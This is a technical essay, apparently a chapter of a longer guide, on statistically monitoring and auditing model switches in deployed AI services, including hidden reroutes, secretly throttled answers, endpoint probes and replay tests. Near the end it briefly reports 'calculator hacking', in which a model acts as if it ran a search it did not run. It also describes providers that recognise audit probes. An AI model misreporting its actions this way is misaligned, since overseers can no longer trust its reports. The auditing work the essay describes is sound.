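The figures in the table assume that the operator knows the 43% baseline rate exactly. An estimate from 200 turns has a standard error of 3.5 points. If the true rate was 39.5% all along, the chart will raise a false alarm about every 1,300 turns instead of every 13,000. It takes about 5,000 turns to reduce the standard error to 0.7 points. *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts* compares several ways to adjust the limits for an estimated baseline and finds that they disagree most when the estimated rate is small.

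A change in what users ask for can also set off the alarm. If a router starts sending harder questions to Haiku, its success rate falls although the switch does no more harm than before. Hospitals have the same difficulty when a surgeon takes on sicker patients. Steiner and Woodall's solution is to give each patient an expected risk and score the outcome against it. For a turn with expected failure probability p, the scores become

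success: ln[1 / (1 − p + Rp)]

failure: ln[R / (1 − p + Rp)]

where R is the increase in the odds of failure that the operator wants to detect. Going from 57% to 64.6% failures multiplies the odds by 1.38, and with p = 0.57 and R = 1.38 the formulas give −0.194 and +0.125 again. On an easy turn, with a 10% expected chance of failure, a failure adds 0.283. On a hard turn, with a 90% chance, it adds only 0.028.

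The expected risk can be estimated by fitting a model to Haiku's unswitched turns, using task type, depth and language, and adding the pair's usual switch effect. A second chart on Haiku's unswitched turns helps locate the cause of a rise. If both charts climb, Haiku or its traffic has changed. If only the post-switch chart climbs, the problem is in the conversation history Haiku receives, perhaps because GPT-5-nano's prompt changed or the application began to shorten histories. A new dated version of either model makes a new pair, whose chart should start from zero with its own baseline.

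### Looking at the data every day

CUSUM suits a change that begins at an unknown date. To find out whether a pair has a switch effect, an operator could collect a fixed number of turns and run one test, as in the sample-size calculation for diluted averages. In practice, people check the dashboard every morning and stop when the result becomes significant, which increases the false-alarm rate. With ten evenly spaced looks, a nominal 5% rate becomes about 19%.

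*Always-valid* tests let the operator check the results any number of times. One version treats the evidence as a bet. The operator starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 0.354 / 0.43 = 0.823 after each success and by 0.646 / 0.57 = 1.133 after each failure. If the true success rate after a switch is 43% or higher, the bet has no expected profit, and the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The operator can check after every turn and stop when the stake reaches 20, which takes about 250 switched turns on average if the true rate is 35.4%.

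The multipliers are the CUSUM scores without the logarithm, and the only other difference is that the stake has no floor. If a pair does well for months, the stake could shrink so far that a new problem would take a very long time to detect. So the bet suits a new pair, where any harm is present from the first day, and CUSUM suits an established pair.

Both methods are valid only if the chance of failure they use is correct given everything that came before. Including several turns from one session would violate this, since those turns tend to fail together. For this reason, Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues for treating a deployed model's outputs as a dependent process, and recommends always-valid methods when people reuse results or read them selectively. Using only the first switch in each session removes most of the dependence. A customer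 who opens forty similar sessions in a day can still distort the result, so it may be necessary to limit how many turns are counted from a heavy user.

### Watching many pairs at once

Nine models make 72 ordered pairs. If each pair has 50 switches a day and its own chart with a threshold of 5, there is a false alarm every three or four days. Raising the threshold to about 9.3 brings the false alarm rate across all 72 charts back to one every 260 days, but it doubles the average delay in detecting a real fall to about 700 turns, or two weeks.

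For a monthly review of which pairs have a switch effect, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a good default. It sorts the 72 p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05 / 72. Every pair up to that point counts as a finding. If the tests are independent, at most 5% of the findings are false on average. Pairs with the same suffix model often share a comparison group, so some of the tests are not independent.

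Continuous monitoring is harder. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows that a chart can't limit the share of false findings at the moment of an alarm if it is sure to raise a false alarm eventually. If nothing has changed and the operator waits for the first alarm, every reported pair is false, however long the wait. Other methods limit the share indefinitely, but their thresholds can rise so high over time that a late change takes very long to detect (*Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, 2026).

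Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose a compromise that lets the permitted error grow with the length of monitoring. Suppose the operator accepts a 10% share of false findings over 90 days. At 50 switches a day, that is 4,500 turns per pair, so the error rate per turn is α = 0.1 / 4,500. To report k pairs at once, the operator needs a CUSUM total of at least ln(72 / (αk)) for each. A single pair needs a total of 15.0, which takes about 1,200 turns, or 24 days, to reach after a real fall. Four pairs that get worse together need 13.6 each, which takes about 21 days.

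Three weeks is too slow for an alarm that only prompts someone to read transcripts. I expect most teams would do better with a threshold near 5 for that alarm and a strict threshold for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as banning a pair of models.

### Pairs that rarely occur

Most pairs will have far fewer than 50 switches a day. At five a day, a threshold of 5 means a delay of ten weeks. A single threshold also produces very different numbers of false alarms per year for busy and quiet pairs, as it does for hospitals of different sizes.

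Pooling gets an answer sooner. An operator can combine all switches into Haiku that have the same cause, or use the additive model of Khraishi and colleagues to share information across pairs. The risk is cancellation, where one prefix model's harm offsets another's benefit. A middle course is to pull each pair's estimate toward its group's average by an amount that depends on how much data it has. The pair's own result gets the weight

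n / (n + v / τ²)

where n is its number of switched turns, v is the variance of a single turn's score, and τ is how much the true effects typically vary between pairs. With v = 0.24 and τ = 4 points, v / τ² is 150. A pair with 50 turns then gets a weight of 25%, with the other 75% on the group average, and a pair with 1,500 turns gets 91%. The pooled chart can raise the alarm, and the separate estimates suggest which pair to inspect first.

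### How many turns to watch

The best number of turns to watch depends on how quickly the effect fades, which the one-turn tests by Khraishi and colleagues can't measure. If the effect halves with every turn, averaging the first two turns gives a signal about 6% clearer than the first turn alone, but averaging five gives a less clear signal than the first turn alone. If the effect keeps 80% of its size from one turn to the next, averaging five turns gives a signal 50% clearer than the first turn alone.

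That second figure assumes that turns in a session succeed or fail independently. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.3, five turns are no better than one, and two or three turns, the best number, improve the signal by only about 12%. The first turn is therefore a sound basis for the alarm in most cases. It is also the only turn whose assistant history comes entirely from other models.

The event-study plot should extend further, to +5 or +10, so that an operator can see whether the effect fades in a particular service. The effect may instead grow, since a suffix model could answer the first turn well and then rely on an inherited error at the fourth. Monitoring agents also requires a longer view because the first call after a switch may only open a file, which gives a monitor little to score. For agents, the operator should check tool errors on the first few calls and compare the result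 of the whole task with unswitched runs that had reached the same step.

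## Detecting switches that were not recorded

An operator can check the first turn after a switch only if somebody knows about the switch. Twice in 2026, a leading AI company changed how it answered some requests without telling the people who sent them. A log of which model served each turn would have revealed only one of the changes.

### Two changes without notice

On February 12, 2026, a user of OpenAI's coding tool Codex noticed that it had suddenly become much slower and felt different. The user had selected GPT-5.3-Codex but, after turning on Codex's logs, found `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11` in a response's `model` field. The user reported this on Hacker News in a post titled *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026).

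OpenAI attributed the switches to a safety check. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published a week earlier, announced classifiers that look for suspicious hacking activity. It warned that the classifiers might affect legitimate developers while the company adjusted them, but did not say that an older model might take over. A further company statement, which a user copied into the OpenAI developer forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, confirmed that the checks were rerouting people and promised notifications in every version of Codex. Codex displayed such a notice by the end of April, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a guide for Codex users.

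Developers who call OpenAI's models directly get an error with the code `cyber_policy` instead, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. Their own software then makes any switch and can record it.

A log with both model names would have revealed the Codex switch on the first rerouted turn, without any statistics. The information was in every response, but Codex didn't show it to users.

The June case was harder to detect. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9 with a 319-page system card, a document about the model's safety. Goldman reported that one paragraph of the card disclosed that Fable 5 would give weaker answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. The card described this safeguard as "not visible to the user". *Anthropic apologized for secretly throttling Claude Fable 5* lists the methods the card named: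 modifying the prompt, steering vectors (numbers added to the model's internal activity to change its behavior) and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adjusts a small set of weights. None of these requires a different model name, so a log would have shown Fable 5 as both the requested and the served model.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Even if every weakened answer had failed, Fable 5's overall success rate would have dropped by at most 0.03 percentage points. At the success rate in the earlier Haiku example, an operator would need more than 40 million turns per period to detect a drop of that size. The public found out because Anthropic disclosed the policy in the card.

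After a day of criticism, Anthropic apologized and said it would make the safeguard visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the company's reasons for hiding it. Anthropic wanted to release the model quickly, and a visible safeguard takes longer to build because it has to withstand probing. The company also said a hidden safeguard can target requests more narrowly, with fewer false positives. Under the new policy, flagged requests fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and the API returns a reason for the refusal, so a per-turn log can record the switch.

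### What can change under a constant name

Some model names are *aliases*, which the provider can point at a different version. OpenAI warns users of its cybersecurity models that "alias resolution can change" and depends on what access the company has approved, so a test project and a production project could send the same name and reach different models. A name that appears to specify an exact version can also be redirected. On January 29, 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues matched this entry in the company's public changelog to a change their own monitor had found (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026).

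A provider can also *quantize* a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits so that it costs less to run. This can lower some test scores more than others. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared models with their 8-bit versions. Llama 3 70B dropped from 78.2% to 77.8% on a test of general knowledge, while the smaller Llama 3 8B dropped from 20.4% to 15.2% on a math test.

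Server faults can also cause unrecorded switches, as in Anthropic's 2025 misrouting incident. So can instructions that the provider adds without showing the customer. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three occasions in 2025 when users of the social network X got a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

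The risk is greatest with resellers that don't document where their models come from. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 such services used in 187 academic papers and tested three of them closely. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own API and about 37% through each of the three resellers. Of 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as offered by one provider), 11 failed a test that tries to identify a model from its answers to crafted questions. The paper cautions that a difference in behavior doesn't show what caused it, and that an endpoint that passes today may serve something else tomorrow.

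### Signs an operator already has

The easiest check is to save every identifier the provider returns and set an alert for new values. Along with the model name, some providers return a code for the server configuration, such as OpenAI's `system_fingerprint`. When the provider fills it in, a new value can indicate a change that the model name doesn't show. But the code is still the provider's own report of what it did, and a safeguard that modifies one prompt in 3,000 may not change it.

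A cache miss in the middle of an active session may also indicate an unrecorded switch. Providers save the processed form of a long conversation so that the next request costs less, and one model can't use another's saved copy. However, a miss may also occur because the cache expired or the application edited an early message.

Response times are even more ambiguous evidence of a switch. The Codex user's slow responses turned out to come from GPT-5.2, but another user in the *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* thread complained that GPT-5.3-Codex seemed about three times slower than its predecessor and wondered whether launch-day load was the cause.

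### Comparing two samples of text

If a switch leaves the provider's identifiers unchanged, the operator has to test the model's answers to detect it. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) sets out the approach that later work builds on. The operator collects replies to a fixed set of prompts, does so again later, and tests whether both samples could have come from the same source.

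Their best test counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. It then computes

average match within the old sample + average match within the new sample − 2 × average match between the samples

This quantity is an estimate of the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD. Suppose two replies from the old sample match at 12 of 50 positions on average, as do two from the new sample, but an old and a new reply match at only 9. The MMD is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If nothing had changed, it would be close to zero. To judge whether 6 is large, a program can shuffle the replies between the two samples a thousand times and count how often the resulting MMD is at least 6.

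With 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test detected quantized and watermarked models 77.4% of the time (the median across these changes), at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It always detected swaps to a different model, except for some swaps within the Llama family, which it detected about three-quarters of the time. Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta released, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

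Anyone can download Llama and generate a trustworthy reference sample. For Claude or GPT, the only reference is an earlier sample from the same API. The test can then show that something has changed since that sample, but not whether the sample came from the right model.

The test is much weaker when only some replies are substituted. When Cai and colleagues took a fifth of the replies from a quantized model and the rest from the original, the test raised an alarm about as often as it would have by chance. They also tried simpler methods. Asking a model which model it is fails if a system prompt tells it to claim another identity, and even without such a prompt, models gave unreliable answers about their size. Comparing replies word for word at temperature 0 also failed, because the output of commercial services never exactly matched that of a local copy of the same model.

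Two later methods make better use of each reply but need more access. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) requires a trusted local copy of the model. For each prompt, the auditor takes one reply from the API and ranks it among the local copy's replies, typically 100 according to *DiFR* (2025). If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The method in *DiFR* compares individual tokens with those of a reference model that uses the same random seed. Neither method works if the operator can't obtain the model's weights.

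### Probes of a single token

Long replies make continuous monitoring expensive. Chauvin and colleagues found that one token of output is enough to detect a change if the API returns *log probabilities*, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely next tokens. They probe the model with the single letter "x". The log probabilities vary slightly even when the model stays the same, partly because servers process requests in changing batches, so the test compares averages over several requests.

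The team tested the one-token probe on 290 altered versions of five small open models, some changed by a single step of extra training. They measured AUC, the chance that a test gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one (0.5 is guessing). The one-token probe scored 0.915, a set of 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, and the MMD test scored 0.670. The MMD test does worse here than in Gao's experiments because many of these changes are much smaller.

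The team ran the probe hourly on 189 live endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models with published weights, and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Nobody confirmed the changes at the time. Two hosting companies replied to questions but wouldn't give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

Only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach on OpenRouter returned log probabilities, and Cai and colleagues list Anthropic among the providers that didn't offer them in March 2025. The 2026 study by Chauvin and colleagues therefore uses only the text that models return. It looks for *border inputs*, prompts for which the model gives two possible first tokens almost the same probability. At temperature 0, the model sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and it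 then returns the same token every time.

If two tokens are equally likely, three requests will all return the same one with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 25%, even when nothing has changed. A monitor that relied on one prompt would therefore raise a false alarm in a quarter of its checks. With five independent prompts, the chance that all five produce three matching tokens is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%, which still means roughly nine false alarms in a year of hourly checks.

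With five prompts and three requests per prompt, the method reached an AUC of 0.9. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 live endpoints, it found eight lasting changes, including Together's redirected Mistral model. The team left out expensive endpoints, so the results provide little evidence about the strongest models. The method also failed on two endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because the first token was not visible. The standard interfaces for Claude, GPT and Gemini don't reveal raw reasoning either.

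The table gives costs at the prices of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

| Method | What it needs | A year of hourly checks | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned names and fingerprints | A provider that reports them accurately | Nothing extra | Whatever the provider leaves out |
| Cache misses and latency | The operator's own logs | Nothing extra | Load, expired caches and edits look the same |
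| 100 benchmark questions | Known answers | $332 | Changes that don't affect accuracy |
| MMD test on replies | A stored reference sample | $146 | Small or partial changes |
| Border inputs | Temperature 0 and a visible first token | $2.20 | Changes that affect only some requests |
| Log probabilities | An API that returns them | $0.14 | Changes that affect only some requests |

An operator can run one of the cheap probes every hour and use the more expensive tests only when that probe detects a change. The probes should be sent from the production account, because an account's access rights can determine which model the operator gets when it requests a given name. The probes can't distinguish a new model from a new type of graphics card, so the next step after an alarm is to rerun the operator's own quality tests.

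### Testing every hour

An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 440 false alarms a year. *Who Drifted* (2026) applied an ordinary significance test to a rolling window of scores after every observation. On two datasets, the test raised an alarm in 75% and 67% of the streams in which nothing had changed. When a change did occur, 16 of 60 alarms on one dataset and 10 of 60 on the other came before the change. An always-valid test, of the kind described for checking a dashboard daily, kept false alarms under control.

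That study also examined a problem with using a language model to judge replies. The judge is often behind an API too and can change without notice, which makes the monitored system look better or worse. To distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the monitored system, an operator can have the judge regularly score a fixed set of stored replies. If those scores change, the judge has changed.

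*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) notes that classic change-detection methods assume the data follow a known or simple distribution before the change, which is unrealistic for free-form text. A probe avoids this problem because it reduces each check to one number and the operator can collect as many unchanged examples as needed.

Stricter rules reduce false alarms but miss short-lived changes. In the log-probability study, the program compared 24 hourly samples with the next 24 and flagged only jumps of at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average. The border-input study counted a change only if the old and new behavior each lasted at least four days, so it would miss a fault that lasted one afternoon.

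### Finding a switch inside one session

Probes test whether an endpoint has changed for all users, but an operator may suspect that only one session moved to another model partway through, as happened to the Codex user. The only direct evidence is then the replies in that session, which vary for many reasons. A reply may be short because a new model wrote it or because the user asked a yes-or-no question.

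Suppose a session has 20 replies and the operator has two candidate models. For each reply, a monitor can calculate how many times more likely it is under the second model than under the first, then add up the logarithms of these ratios, as a CUSUM does. If the operator is testing one particular switch point, perhaps because an outage began then, an alarm threshold of ln(1/0.05) = 3.0 keeps the chance of a false alarm below 5%. If the switch could have come before any of the last 19 replies, there are 19 chances of a misleading run, so the threshold has to rise to ln(19/0.05) = 5.9 to keep the same error rate.

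How many replies this takes depends on how different the models are. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a trained text classifier named the right model about 98% of the time when the candidates were different models, and about 80% when they were a larger and a smaller model from one series. In their own tests on quantized copies, accuracy was about 50%, the same as guessing. If errors are independent and equally common in both directions, the averages work out as follows:

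| Evidence from each reply | Replies needed at a known point | Replies needed at an unknown point |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, different models (98%) | 1 | 2 |
| Classifier, same series (80%) | 5 | 8 |
| Pass or fail, success falling from 43% to 35.4% | 250 | 500 |
| Classifier, quantized copy (50%) | No number is enough | No number is enough |

Only replies written after the switch count toward these totals. In a 20-reply session, a switch at reply 16 to a smaller model from the same series would probably go undetected, and a drop in quality alone could never be enough to reveal it. Şenol's experiments also suggest that switches are hard to detect in short sessions. The detectors averaged scores over 10 to 30 turns, mainly 20, and Şenol counted an alarm as a success up to 33 turns after a change, though most chat sessions end long before that.

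Classifiers are probably less accurate at detecting a switch than these figures suggest. The figures come from replies to separate prompts, whereas a suffix model continues from another model's text and may copy its format and habits. A smaller model that imitates its predecessor is harder to recognize. No published study seems to have tested a classifier on the first turns after a switch.

False alarms are a bigger problem when switches are rare. If one session in 1,000 contains an unrecorded switch, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate per session would produce about 50 false alarms for each real switch, even if it caught every switch. An operator could use such a monitor to choose transcripts for someone to read, but not to decide which model wrote a reply.

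One session provides weak evidence of a switch, so when switches are recorded, an operator can align many sessions at the switch and combine their evidence. This works for unrecorded switches only if every session changed at about the same time. For example, if an hourly probe shows that an alias moved to a different model between 2 and 3 p.m., the operator can mark all sessions that were open then and compare their next turns with those of sessions from the day before. If the provider moves sessions one at a time, the operator has no common switch time to use for alignment.

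### What stays undetectable

Fixed probes can all miss a change that depends on the content of the request. Fable 5's hidden safeguard responded to questions about AI development, so a probe that sends only the letter "x" would not trigger it. If an operator sent a random sample of ordinary traffic instead, it would take about 10,000 requests to have a 95% chance of including even one affected answer, and nothing would mark that answer as different. The operator could write questions meant to trigger the safeguard, but it was there from the first day, so there would be no unaffected answers to compare with, and the operator could not tell whether weak answers on AI research came from the safeguard or from the model's own limits.

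Rare random faults are nearly as hard to detect. At the 0.8% rate seen early in the 2025 misrouting, a monitor that sends 15 requests an hour would reach a faulty server about three times a day. Each of these requests would usually produce one odd reply among that hour's 15, which looks like ordinary noise.

A dishonest provider could also recognize the probes. Cai and colleagues describe a service that sends known test questions to the advertised model and everything else to a cheaper one. Probes drawn from the operator's own traffic are harder to recognize, but a provider might still detect them.

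The strongest protection that Cai and colleagues consider is a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area of a processor that can prove which code and weights it ran. In their test with a small Llama model and 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced tokens per second by less than 3%. However, the provider has to set it up, and customers need a published fingerprint of the correct weights and software to check the proof against. Until providers offer this for closed models, operators depend on them to disclose changes of this kind.

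## Testing a pair of models before allowing the switch

Monitoring finds a harmful switch only after it has reached some users. But operators choose many switches in advance, when they name a backup for outages, write a router's rules or schedule an upgrade, so they can test those pairs of models first. Khraishi and colleagues propose a "handoff regression", or more plainly a *replay test*. Before allowing a switch, the operator runs the model that would take over on stored conversations that the other model began.

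### Running a replay test

To test a switch from model A to model B, an operator can:

1. Take stored conversations that A wrote and cut each one after a user message where a switch could happen. Sample by task and by depth, and make only one cut per conversation to keep the results independent.
2. Send each of these prefixes to B from the production account, with the prompt, tools and settings B would have after a real switch. B then also loses the same reasoning blocks as it would in service.
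3. Score B's replies with the checks the live monitor uses.
4. Subtract a baseline score for each prefix, average the differences and use a bootstrap to put an interval around the average.
5. Allow the pair, block it, or allow it with a safeguard.

The sample needs enough long conversations to measure the effect in them, but the overall average should weight short and long conversations by their share of live switches. Suppose the effect is −1 point in short conversations and −6 points in long ones, and 80% of live switches happen in short ones. The average effect is then 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−6) = −2.0 points, while an unweighted average of two equal samples would give −3.5. The separate figures are also useful because the operator may decide to allow the switch only in short conversations.

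OpenAI runs something close to the first three steps before it releases a model. As Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the company samples user turns from recent ChatGPT conversations, deletes everything after each one and has the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as lying about tools. If the conversation already contains an assistant turn, this reproduces a switch from the old model to the new one. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that predicted rates were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the rates after release, and that the results have informed deployment decisions. For GPT-5.4, assuming that the previous model's rates would continue worked about as well overall, but replaying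 conversations gave closer predictions for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the test setup and the production system, so careless work in step 2 can make the estimate badly wrong.

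Agents are harder to replay because, as with shadow answers, the candidate's tool calls must not reach live systems. For its coding agents, OpenAI has another model simulate the tools' responses. A GPT-5.4 judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating model could consult the original run, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only network services. Without these sources, the judge made this mistake 11.6% of the time.

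### The missing baseline

To estimate Δ(A→B), the operator needs to know how B would have done if it had written the earlier turns itself, which the logs don't record. Feeding B the logged user messages one by one is only a partial solution, because the user wrote those messages in response to A. In a real conversation that Huang and colleagues reproduce, a user asks for references and then complains, "The second one is not working." If B had offered different references, the complaint might make no sense.

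Li, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Ditch the Gold Standard*, measured how often this happens. They took 100 conversations between two people about a text and replaced the original answers with a model's while keeping the questions as written, which made 23% of the questions invalid. In one case, the questioner asks for a band's first song and then asks "How did it fare?", but the model had failed to name a song. The models were weak by today's standards, and better ones would make fewer mistakes, but mistakes were not the only cause. The largest group of invalid questions referred to something that was no longer in the conversation, and in 37% of that group the model had given a different but correct answer to an open question. A program designed to find and rewrite such questions missed 28% of them.

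Self-contained messages are safe to replay. Huang and colleagues had a language model classify user turns in real multi-turn conversations, and it judged 36.4% to be self-contained. But an operator who replayed only those turns would test the conversations in which history matters least, and would probably underestimate the switch effect.

### Ways to get a comparison

| Method | What the operator compares | What the difference estimates | Main weakness |
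|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted user | B after A's turns and B after its own, with the same user messages | Δ, for users who never react | Messages may not fit B's answers |
| Simulated user | The same, with a model playing the user | Δ, with imitated reactions | The simulator may treat A and B differently |
| Same prefix | B's next turn and A's next turn, both after A's turns | The visible change, s(A→B) − s(A→A) | Doesn't show how B would have done alone |
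| Task rerun, for agents | B taking over, B alone and A alone on the same task | Both | B must be able to start the task again |

Khraishi and colleagues used scripted users. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) does too, and states that effects measured this way exclude any later adaptation by the user. Rerunning a conversation can change the outcome even if nobody edits the history, so Li, Li and colleagues compared their edited replays with unedited ones on a subset of conversations. For the same reason, an operator should generate both sides of a comparison afresh, in the same test setup, and not compare new replies with old logged scores.

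Simulated users can react to what B writes, but the choice of simulator can affect the results as much as the switch does. In Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues' *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a GPT-4o agent completed 67.0% of retail service tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. That difference of 8.9 percentage points is larger than the 7.6 points Claude Haiku 4.5 lost when it took over from GPT-5-nano. When people in the United States played the customer, success rates differed from the simulated ones by an average of 15.1 points across difficulty levels.

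Using one simulator for both A→B and B→B cancels the errors that affect both runs equally. It doesn't cancel favoritism toward one model's work, which is hard to detect. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users ten kinds of fault and tested whether four existing evaluation methods detected them. The best methods detected six, and none detected favoritism toward a chosen agent. The team's own method detected all ten, but the team had also designed the faults. An operator can reduce the risk by choosing a simulator from a different family than A and B and having people read some of its conversations.

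Comparing both models on the same prefix is the cheapest method and suits real logs best, because the user's last message was a response to A. Router developers already collect similar data. Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues' *Switchcraft*, a Microsoft router for tool-using agents, was trained on eight models' answers to the same benchmark turns and learned to pick the cheapest model likely to be right. It matched the best single model's accuracy at 84% lower cost. But such data can't show whether a model did worse because it inherited the conversation, since there is no baseline in which each model wrote its own history. If B already serves similar conversations from the start, an operator can still get a rough Δ, as with a hold-out, by taking the gap between the two models' scores on the shared prefix and subtracting the gap between their solo scores on conversations of the same kind.

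Once GPT-5.4 was deployed, OpenAI could run a comparison that included real users' reactions. Williams and colleagues used the same test setup to have GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment and from GPT-5.2's. (Their arrow notation puts the continuing model first, the reverse of the order used here.) The misbehavior rates differed by a factor of about 2.5 at most. Because the conversations were different, that factor includes changes in what users asked for as well as the effect of inheriting GPT-5.2's text. The comparison also requires the new model to be in deployment already, so it can't inform the decision to release it.

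The problem doesn't arise with coding agents when the user states the task once and then leaves. In *The Handoff Tax*, Haiku 4.5 alone passed 60.7% of tasks, Opus 4.7 alone passed 79.2%, and Opus passed 69.2% when it took over Haiku's unfinished work with the full history. The visible change from Haiku alone is +8.5 points, while Δ, measured against Opus alone, is −10.0. When the stronger Sol took over from GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were +8.8 and −16.2. An operator who measured only the visible change would approve both switches and miss that the stronger model would have done much better from a fresh start.

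*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) shows how to choose when one agent should hand over to another. The researchers froze the code at three events any log would show: the first edit to the source code, the first test result after an edit, and the first edit after a failed test. This turned 75 tasks into 181 test cases. In 61 of these cases, the first agent had already solved the problem, so the second only had to avoid breaking the solution. An operator should report such cases separately, because combining them with the rest can hide failures to finish incomplete work.

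### Deciding whether to allow the pair

A loss that isn't statistically significant may just mean that the test was too small. Approving a pair calls for a *non-inferiority* test, in which the operator first sets a margin, the largest loss it would accept. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives the rule for replacing one model with another: accept the candidate if the lower confidence bound on the difference is above minus the margin. For a switch, this leads to three outcomes:

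- If the whole interval is above −m, where m is the margin, allow the pair.
- If the whole interval is below −m, block it.
- If the interval contains −m, test more prefixes or add a safeguard, then repeat the test with the safeguard in place.

Switching from GPT-5-nano to Haiku on Multi-IF produced the largest loss in the experiment, a measured effect of −7.6 points. The effect was significant at the 95% level but not at 99%, which implies a 90% interval of very roughly −13 to −2. With a margin of 3 points, a test on 200 conversations would neither allow nor block this switch, because the interval includes −3.

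The number of prefixes needed to clear a pair that does no harm is about

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × v / m²

where v is the variance of the per-conversation differences. The two constants give a 5% chance of approving a pair whose true loss equals the margin and an 80% chance of approving a harmless one. If the switch changes the outcome in 20% of conversations, as often for better as for worse, v is 0.2 and a 3-point margin requires about 1,400 prefixes. With 200 prefixes, the smallest workable margin is about 8 points.

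*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) used 542 tasks and a 3-point margin to test whether compressed models were nearly as good as higher-precision versions. One model size passed clearly, while two narrowly failed, with adjusted p-values of 0.051. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), two standard tests gave p-values of 0.049 and 0.054 for the same pair of models. Operators should therefore choose both the margin and the test before they see the results. An operator who picks the best of eight backups should also retest it on fresh prefixes, because its high score is probably partly due to luck.

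The right comparison depends on whether A is still available. If it is, the visible change shows whether moving a conversation to B would help its user, while a negative Δ suggests saving B for new conversations. In an outage, A can't answer, so the operator should compare the possible backups with each other on the same prefixes. An operator may reasonably block a pair for upgrades but allow it for outages.

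Replay tests can't rule out rare harms. If 1,000 replies contain no dangerous answer, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%. Even with its far larger samples, OpenAI doesn't expect to measure behavior that occurs less often than once in 200,000 messages.

### The cost of testing every pair

K models form K(K − 1) ordered pairs, so the nine models that Khraishi and colleagues tested gave 72 switches, or 81 combinations with the baselines. A CoQA conversation has ten assistant turns, so generating every combination from scratch would have taken 810 model calls per episode. Instead, they had each model write its first nine turns once (81 calls), stored those turns, and generated only the final turn for each of the 81 combinations. This took 162 calls per episode, or 32,400 for 200 episodes, which is 80% fewer than the 162,000 otherwise needed. On Multi-IF, which has only three turns, the reduction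 is 59%.

An operator's logs already contain A's turns, so each A→B reply takes one call, and most of the calls go toward the baseline. But few operators need to test all 72 pairs. A service with one main model and two backups has only four pairs if sessions can return to the main model but never move between backups. Replacing one model in a pool of nine creates 16 new pairs, eight with the new model as the prefix and eight as the suffix.

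### Predicting pairs nobody has tested

The additive model of Khraishi and colleagues can help decide which pairs to test first:

Δ(A→B) = μ + α_A + β_B

Here μ is the average effect of all switches. The *prefix influence* α_A is how much better or worse than average other models do after A's turns. The *suffix susceptibility* β_B is how much better or worse than average B does when it continues other models' conversations. The α values add up to zero, as do the β values, so the equation predicts all 72 effects from 17 independent numbers. The *residual* is the difference between a measured effect and its prediction.

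For a switch from GPT-5-nano to DeepSeek V3.2 on CoQA, a fit to the published table gives μ = +0.004, α = −0.014 for GPT-5-nano and β = −0.024 for DeepSeek. Their unrounded sum is −0.033, or a loss of 3.3 points. The measured loss was 4.5 points, so about three-quarters of it reflects how the two models behave in general. The rest is either specific to this pair or chance.

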